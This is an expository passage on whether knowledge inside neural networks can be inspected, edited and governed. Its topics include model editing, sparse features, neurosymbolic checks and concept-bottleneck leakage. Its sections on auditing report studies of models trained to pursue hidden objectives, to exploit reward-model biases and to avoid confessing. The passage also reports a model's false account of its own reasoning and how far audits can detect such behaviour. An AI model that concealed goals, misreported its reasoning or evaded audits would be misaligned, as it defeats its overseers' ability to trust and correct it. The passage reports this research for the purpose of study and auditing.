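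The argument for declarative representation still holds only for the specification. A specification such as "Nobody who lives abroad travels free" can be true or false, and it contains no steps. An auditor who relies on a proof that a program meets this specification has to read the specification, whether the program is declarative or procedural. This resembles Kowalski's separation of logic from control, except that the specification and the program may be different documents by different people.

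### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

An extreme example of relying on a statement without reading what supports it comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no accompanying paper. The proof consisted entirely of 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line every second without sleeping would take more than six months.

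An auditor needs to read very little of this. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The formal statement is that wherever this function equals zero, apart from certain known points, the real part of the input is 1/2. The statement and the definition of the function were already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added them. The auditor does need to read those definitions carefully, because if one were wrong, a computer could correctly certify a proof about some other function.

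The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. It gave four grounds:

| What had to hold | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof |
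| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Every step is valid | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise "prove" any theorem by adding it as an axiom. One independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

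So people could be certain that the hypothesis was true before anyone had explained why. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. People can fully audit a result without understanding it, at least when everyone agrees on the statement to check. Mathematicians had agreed on this one since 1859, and it fits in a few lines. A benefits agency rarely has a short, agreed statement that covers the whole of its law.

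### A simple rule that broke the law

Australia's Robodebt scheme had the opposite problem: its central rule was easy to understand and unlawful. From 2015 the government used automated checks to look for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. Those benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for longer periods, often a whole year. Where people did not provide more detailed records, the system spread the total evenly:

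```
Income in each fortnight = annual income ÷ 26
```

Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, then has no work until the end of June. She claims benefits for the 13 fortnights without work and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of A$1,000 in each fortnight, so the system calculates that she owes money.

This formula has no contradictions or redundant parts, and it has no gaps because it gives an answer for every fortnight. To check it against the law, someone would first have had to write down what the law required. The check would then have failed immediately, with the casual worker as a counterexample.

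Government lawyers found the problem without a formal check. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported that they had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The scheme went ahead anyway, and ran until the government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The lawyers could identify the fault because the rule was readable, but that did not give them the power to stop its use.

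The European Union's AI Act (2024) would probably not cover such a formula. Under its definition, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the accompanying explanation excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The explanation includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded, so a modern MYCIN would probably count as AI even though people had written all its rules. The Act classifies AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, and requires documentation, testing and human oversight. These requirements would probably not apply to an agency that automated Robodebt's averaging in Europe, although it would still have to obey data-protection and social-security law.

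## How far the knowledge inside a neural network can be inspected

Robodebt's averaging formula was easy to inspect because somebody had written it down, but nobody writes down what a large language model knows. Such a model is a neural network, and its knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the real next word more likely. These steps repeat an enormous number of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on reading such networks, points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

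A language model stores facts and the steps that apply them in the same weights, rather than as written statements or code. It can probably answer that a 70-year-old in Cork travels free, but no single weight contains the age limit of 66, and no line of code tests the person's age. The weights that produce this answer also help the model conjugate French verbs. Anthropic writes that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

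A network's weights meet only one of Brian Smith's two conditions for a knowledge base. They cause the network's behaviour, but outsiders can't read them as statements about the world. Researchers are trying to find ways to read them like this, and the inspector's six questions are one way to measure their progress.

### Finding one fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Attention components copy information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward modules then process each token separately.

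Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every hidden state.
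2. They add random noise to the tokens of the name, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. They keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again, that hidden state carried information about the fact.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward modules accounted for much more of this effect than attention did. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that these modules work like a lookup table that takes a name and returns facts about the thing named.

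### Rewriting it

Their editing method, ROME, treats one grid of weights W in a feed-forward module as the table. A key k, which is a list of numbers representing the subject, goes in, and a value v = Wk comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* by running the name through the model after various random beginnings and averaging the results. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" but barely changes what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes the weights:

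Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new weights by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the Space Needle's key now produces exactly the intended value. The formula minimises the change to other entries but doesn't eliminate it. In the simplified case where C drops out and k\* has length 1, if another Seattle landmark's key has a dot product of 0.6 with k\*, its value shifts by 60% of the change made to the Space Needle's value. In the free-travel rules, by contrast, editing the age in one rule can't alter the age in another.

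On a set of false facts chosen to be difficult, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician".

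Each edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle does not change its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit. In Prolog, by contrast, queries can use the single fact `on(a, b)` to find both what a is on and what is on b.

A year later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME worked almost equally well at nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

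A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor has found where the fact is stored. A programmer could similarly leave the age of 66 in line 2 of the free-travel routine and add a last line that changes the answer for 66-year-olds. The program would then give the intended output, but the age limit would still be stored in line 2.

### What follows from a changed fact

When a clerk records that Nora has moved to Spain, the free-travel engine stops giving her a pass without any further edit, because it works out the pass from the facts. When a fact is edited in a language model, related answers often don't change to match. RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether they do. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that changed the weights scored below 50% on it, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

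More recent editing methods still miss many consequences of an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits with its own method and with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. The two methods got 26% and 21% of the logical implications right, and about half of the questions that start from the edited fact and ask for something further. Both scored zero on questions that reach the edited subject through someone else. For example, if an edit makes Lena a citizen of Japan, such a question might ask for the citizenship of her brother's only sister.

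Even an edit that appears to work can be superficial. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), the success rate of the editing method ROME on one set of questions fell from 95.5% under the usual tests to 58.5% under conditions closer to real use.

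A false fact implanted by training on many documents affects more of a model's behavior than one implanted by rewriting a table entry. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. To test one of them, that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit, which rewrites the entry, mostly failed these tests. Models trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents usually passed, and they often defended the false fact in a debate with another model.

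The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Which belief a user sees therefore depends on the question. If the two beliefs had been in a knowledge base, a consistency check could have reported the contradiction before anyone used it.

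Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, offers an explanation of why models miss the consequences of facts they have learned. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a few sentences), small models could repeat a new fact, such as that Lena's country is Japan, 97–100% of the time. They usually also knew the second fact needed for a two-step question, such as who Japan's head of state is. But when asked for the head of state of Lena's country without writing out any steps, they were right only about 30% of the time.

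Shi found that the model works out "Lena's country" in its middle layers and needs to have Japan there in order to look up the head of state. Fine-tuning mainly changes the word that comes out at the end, so the middle layers still hold something closer to the old country. When Shi replaced the hidden state at that point with the one the model has when it reads about Japan, accuracy roughly doubled in one model. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that hidden state itself. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, were:

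| | Two-step questions answered correctly | Same kind of fact about other subjects, still correct | Unrelated facts, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE, which adds practice questions | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |
| Unedited model, asked about its original facts | 54% | – | – |

This is progress, since the model combined an edited fact with others more often than it combined facts it had learned in the usual way. But editing one person's citizenship also made about a third of the correct answers about other people's citizenship wrong. Models edited with AlphaEdit kept 93–99% of other facts intact, but answered only about half of the two-step questions. Changing one entry in a knowledge base leaves unrelated facts intact and updates the answers that depend on that entry, and no method yet does both in a neural network. Shi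 tested models with 7 to 14 billion weights, so the largest current models may behave differently.

### Reading the steps behind an answer

The next difficulty is to see which pieces of knowledge produced a given answer. Researchers can't do this neuron by neuron, because a single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

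x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises the program for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Researchers call the patterns sparse features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it, such as passages about Texas. These labels are guesses made after the features are learned, unlike the names in a knowledge base, which its author chooses before using them.

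In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a related technique to trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward modules that used 30 million sparse features and gave roughly the same outputs. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer, then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. Because the graph described the substitute, they tested it by suppressing features in the original model.

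When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes.

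One of their examples resembles MYCIN's work. The model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and signs of liver trouble. Told to pick one further symptom to ask about, it chose disturbed vision. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead chose loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. If a doctor had typed WHY, MYCIN would similarly have given the suspected disease as the reason for its question.

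However, MYCIN could give such an answer for every question it asked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another.

### How the model added 36 and 59

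Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how the model adds two-digit numbers. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. The model got the correct answer, 95, by two routes that ran side by side:

- One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other route found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as if the model had memorised a table of one-digit sums.

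A number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route carried a 1.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers found no sign of it in the computation. They explain that the model learned to add and learned to describe addition in separate ways. Its descriptions imitate its training text, in which people explain how they add.

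MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had just run. The language model's account is more like a programmer's comment, which describes the code but isn't produced by running it, so an inspector can't get a trace simply by asking the model for one.

However, the two routes the model actually uses are easy to follow once someone has found them. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found an equally clear method in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents the numbers as positions on circles, a bit like the hands of several clocks.

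### Doubts about sparse features

These examples show that a network can contain readable steps, but not that sparse features are a reliable way to find them. Barez and colleagues list several known faults: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some appear or vanish when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can score well on the usual functional tests even when its features are not reproducible. Two auditors of the same model could therefore get different lists of what it contains, and they could not use good scores to decide which list to trust.

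In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites that post and examines the more basic question of whether the trained features do better than random ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help anyone predict what a model will do. They collected mistakes and oddities from models' responses to real users' requests. In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, the error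 appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

Before each such change was run, another AI model read the conversation and the proposed change and estimated whether the behaviour would differ. Its estimates were no more accurate when it could also consult sparse features or either of two newer tools that describe hidden states in plain English. This held for several predicting models and different settings. The tools' descriptions often included both the cause and the effect, such as the names and the wrong range, but in a check of one tool, they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

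On this evidence, current tools for reading a network's internals do not help predict its natural behaviour once one has read the conversation. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of thousands of such experiments, the models became substantially better at predicting how a change would affect their own answers.

### Where the knowledge came from

An inspector cannot use any of these methods to learn why a piece of knowledge is correct. The nearest substitute is to find the training documents that influenced an answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly individual documents had influenced two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They searched a 2.5-billion-token sample of the training text.

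For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents tended to show a method, such as a formula or a piece of code, rather than the answer. The same documents influenced many problems of the same type.

The old distinction between knowing facts and knowing procedures is therefore visible in the training text, even though the weights don't keep the two apart. For a factual answer, an influential document resembles the links that the British Coal project kept between rules and their sources. If a model gives 66 as the age for free travel, the document might show that the number came from a government page in 2025. It would not show whether the page is still right or why the government chose that age. Finding such documents also requires access to the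 training text, which outside auditors usually don't have.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The hardest question is whether an inspector can rule out a given outcome. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to pursue a goal without disclosing it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The trained model's hidden goal was to exploit the reward model's supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Four teams who didn't know the goal investigated the model.

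*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which three of four teams found what they were looking for in a model. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, and used a mixture of sparse features, probing questions and searches of the training text. The fourth team could only question the model. This suggests that access matters, but there were only four teams and they used several methods, so the result can't show how much the sparse features contributed.

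Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps inside a model trained in a similar way. Features representing the reward model's biases were active in every conversation with a user, even those about unrelated subjects. When the researchers suppressed these features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested poem about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came through other pathways, which involved ordinary cooking features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an auditor who saw only that change might wrongly conclude that those features were the main cause of the chocolate recommendation.

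Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test to compare auditing tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
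|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing the hidden states to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods don't look inside the network. Sparse features gave little benefit overall, though they sometimes helped. In one set of runs, they raised the agent's rate of discovering a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the helper-model methods reached 15. In another case, the features pointed to programming contests, a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent missed the connection. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about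 two percentage points.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the success of audits by questioning correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model put its planted bias into words. Such audits may therefore miss a bias that a model reveals only in what it does. Researchers planted all these behaviours, and ones that arise in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

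Finding a hidden behaviour is different from proving that none exists. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant steps, so a search that finds nothing is only modestly reassuring.

In the free-travel rules, one short argument showed that nobody on record as living abroad could get a pass. A network's weights are just as exact as those rules, and a computer can calculate its output for any input. But no known part of the network stands for "lives abroad" in every case, so there is nothing for a similar argument to refer to. Testing can't provide the same assurance either. The eight kinds of applicant were enough to test the rules completely, but a user can describe each of them to a language model in endless ways, and Gemma's mistake shows that changing only the names can alter the answer.

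### Which of the declarative gains a network has

Neural networks can use the same piece of knowledge for purposes nobody foresaw, which McCarthy claimed as an advantage of declarative knowledge. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model completes certain references to scientific articles. For example, the model gets the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped this feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They also found that the model uses many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

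Nobody planned this sharing, and it has the same drawback as the shared rule that led to Sean being offered a home alarm. Someone who changed the addition feature to correct a sum might also change dates in a bibliography, and would have no list of the other places where the model uses the feature.

| Claimed gain | In neural networks, late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of knowledge serves several uses | Matched | Networks reuse features across subjects and languages |
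| An inspector can find a given piece | Partly matched | Researchers can find some features, but a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is |
| An inspector can trace an answer | Partly matched | Tracing was informative for about a quarter of prompts, and the model's own account can be false |
| People can change one piece, and its consequences follow | Partly matched | The best recent method carries over many consequences but damages similar facts |
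| A reader can predict behaviour from what the system contains | Missing | Reading the internals has not improved predictions of natural behaviour |
| An auditor can rule out an outcome | Missing | Audits can find a hidden behaviour but can't show that there is none |

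## Does written knowledge govern a neural network that uses it?

Developers who can't read the knowledge in a network's weights can store readable knowledge outside the network, or make its computation pass through readable steps. Either approach restores the benefits of declarative form only if the readable part causes the system to behave as it does, which is Brian Smith's second condition for a knowledge base.

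One way to test whether a written rule governs a neural network is to change the rule and see whether the network's answers change. Suppose the free-travel office gives its chatbot a written rule that free travel starts at 66. The office raises the age in the rule to 67, then asks the chatbot about several 66-year-olds, wording the question differently each time. If all the answers change from yes to no, the rule governs the chatbot. If they stay the same, the rule has no more effect on the chatbot's answers than a comment in code has on what the program does.

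### What language models might learn from Cyc

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models learn to produce plausible text, which isn't always correct, and that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine language models with explicit knowledge. Their template for the explicit part is Cyc, a knowledge base that Doug Lenat's company had been writing by hand for four decades. It contained tens of millions of statements, almost all of them general, such as "animals have heads".

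For example, to conclude that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, a program can chain together statements such as that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, and that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something. Each statement is true only by default, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc records the whole chain and the source of every statement in it, so a user can keep asking why.

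Cyc took about 2,000 person-years to write. Its general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so Cycorp switched it off. More than 1,100 specialised programs do the reasoning instead, often using their own copies of the knowledge in a faster format. An inspector who reads the logical version therefore has to trust that the copies match it.

Lenat and Marcus suggest several ways to combine Cyc with a language model, and in some of them, changing a rule in Cyc would not change what the model does. One of these is to have Cyc generate millions or billions of statements as training text. This might make the model more accurate, but the knowledge would be stored in the model's weights, so correcting a statement in Cyc afterwards would not correct the model.

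Another suggestion is that Cyc could supply the explanations that language models lack. In a similar project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for chains of causes behind statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain led to early osteoporosis and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient data. Such a chain gives a reason to believe the link but doesn't show how the statistical program found it. Cyc's explanation of a language model's answer would have the same limitation.

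Cyc would have more control if it could reject a model's false statements before users saw them, which Lenat and Marcus also propose. This requires translating the model's English into logic. In one attempt they describe, GPT-3 translated a question asking whether "you" had touched something blue in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the blue object and no term for "you".

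### A valid proof of a wrong answer

In many newer systems a language model only translates, and a solver, which is a program that works out what follows from logical statements, does the reasoning. Suppose the free-travel office uses one. A man of 70 writes that he sold his house in Cork last year, is staying with his daughter in Spain, and would like to know whether he travels free. The system produces this:

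```
Rule:         If a person is 66 or over and does not live abroad,
              that person travels free.
Translation:  age = 70; lives abroad = no
Proof:        70 is at least 66, and the person does not live abroad,
              so the person travels free.
```

The rule is correct and the proof is valid, but the answer is wrong because the language model took "staying with his daughter" to mean a visit.

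The rule does govern this system. If the office raises the age to 67, the answer will change for every 66-year-old whose details the model translates correctly. The mistake is also easy to find, since it is in one short line that an inspector can compare with the man's message. But somebody has to make that comparison, because the solver works only from the translation.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, study wrong translations that lead the solver to the same verdict as a correct one. For example, if the solver checks only whether a set of conditions is possible, replacing "greater than" with "less than" may not change the verdict, since both versions may be possible. They prove that a check based on the verdict alone can't do better than chance at telling these wrong translations from correct ones. They also trained a language model to compare a translation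 with the original problem. Given a correct translation and a wrong one, it scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, against 86% for a method based on voting among five translations. However, this approach relies on one neural network to check the work of another.

Even a correct translation and a valid proof can leave people with a false belief. If Nora travels free, it follows logically that she travels free or owns a yacht, but anyone who heard only that conclusion would think she might not travel free. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that fact-checking systems based on logic will miss misleading claims for this reason. It suggests using language models, which tend to reason as people do, to look for conclusions that readers would misunderstand.

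### How often translations are wrong

Estimates of translation accuracy depend heavily on whether a person or a language model checks the translations. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a translation system that scored 97% when a language model judged its translations, but only 67% were correct when the researchers checked them by hand.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning according to both language models that judged them. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that passed Lean but not both models were wrong.

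Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that GPT-5.2 accepted for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own translations. A further review found errors in only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations, so GPT-5.2 was wrong to reject most of them. Current models therefore seem to mistranslate such statements rarely.

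Unlike most textbook theorems, policies often have several possible meanings. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate this as requiring any valid password or token, certificates from both sides, or those certificates plus a signed token. If the company meant the strictest version, enforcing the loosest would let through requests it wanted to block.

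Collecting many translations and choosing the most common meaning produced a rule that was unsafe to enforce for five of 20 Amazon Web Services (AWS) security policies that experts judged. Acar and Goldweber instead have a solver arrange the translations from strict to loose. The search starts from a strict translation. At each step, a language model decides whether the extra cases that the next translation allows would still satisfy the policy, and the search stops when they wouldn't. This method chose a safe rule for all 20 policies, although the researchers found at least three unsafe choices in a larger set of 152.

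Choosing the vocabulary beforehand also helps. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Every student passed some exam" has several acceptable translations. If the system uses one that treats "passed some exam" as a single property, it can't later represent which exam a student passed. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that chat models of 2025 already translated single sentences well when the experimenters supplied the vocabulary.

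### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a system called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy, such as an airline's refund rules. Language models turn the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. For each conversation, several language models each translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

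The solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. In an example from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, a pensioner asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in the low season. The usual senior price is $35.75 with tax, so a chatbot answers no. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. A pensioner who uses 15 of them gets a smaller senior discount but pays about $35.34 in total. The solver found this possibility, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 accepted the wrong answer.

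AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when it released the product to all customers, in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The paper's main results, for policies that nobody had corrected, give a different impression:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow from the policy | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that do not | 10 | 548 |

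An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4%, the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. They recognise that a system that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, so they also report that the checks approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Overall, 42.4% of the decisions were right. The system approved 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same answers without a solver, approved 435, of which 35 (8.0%) were wrong.

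The system is cautious by design, because a false promise to a customer can cost a company more than sending the question to staff. In a small test on an airline's refund policy, several hours of correcting the rules by hand raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated the two wrong approvals. About two-thirds of the test questions were available during that work, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. Some of the work involved deciding what the policy meant. For example, the airline offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one.

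The logical rules only partly determine the outcome. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* tells customers that variable descriptions are the most important factor in accurate translation. If a rule depends on months of employment, the description should explain that two years means 24 months. Someone who read only the rule would miss this. An approval also covers only what the models translated. A student who wrote "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might get approval if the rules had no way to represent a fake note, though the system would probably list that phrase as untranslated.

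According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only return findings, and the customer's own program decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask for more information. A written policy therefore governs the chatbot only if that program withholds every answer the solver has not approved. The translation must also be correct and leave out nothing that matters. Under these conditions, an inspector can change a rule, trace an answer and rule out an outcome much as with an ordinary knowledge base.

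### Named concepts inside a network

A concept bottleneck model puts human-readable concepts inside the network. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes its two stages. The first takes an input x, such as a photograph, and produces a list of scores ĉ = g(x) for named concepts such as "young" or "wearing glasses". The second predicts the final label from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ), so in principle the named concepts fully determine the result. If the model wrongly scores someone as young, a user can correct that score and see how the prediction changes.

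But the scores can also contain information that their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model classifies a picture as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". This is possible because a score is a number, not a yes or no. The first stage could learn to give 0.91 to most young people and 0.93 to those wearing the team's shirt. A person would read both as "probably young", but the second stage could use the difference.

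Researchers define this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells someone about B. If Cᵢ is whether a concept is really present, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it and Y is the correct label, then information about the label has leaked into the score when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

The score for "young" reveals more about whether someone is male than knowing whether they are young would. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where the score for "young" might contain extra information about whether the person wears glasses.

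Leakage undermines users' ability to correct the model, which was supposed to be its advantage. A user who changes the score for "young" also removes the hidden information about the team, so the prediction may change for a reason that has nothing to do with age. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because leakage doesn't make predictions worse. One way to detect it is to give the second stage only concepts that should be irrelevant to the label. If it still predicts well, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts they are named for.

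*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, training each of them once:

| Design | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the label from the image and not from its named concept scores. An auditor who compared the designs by leakage alone would have chosen the one whose readable concept scores had the least effect on the label.

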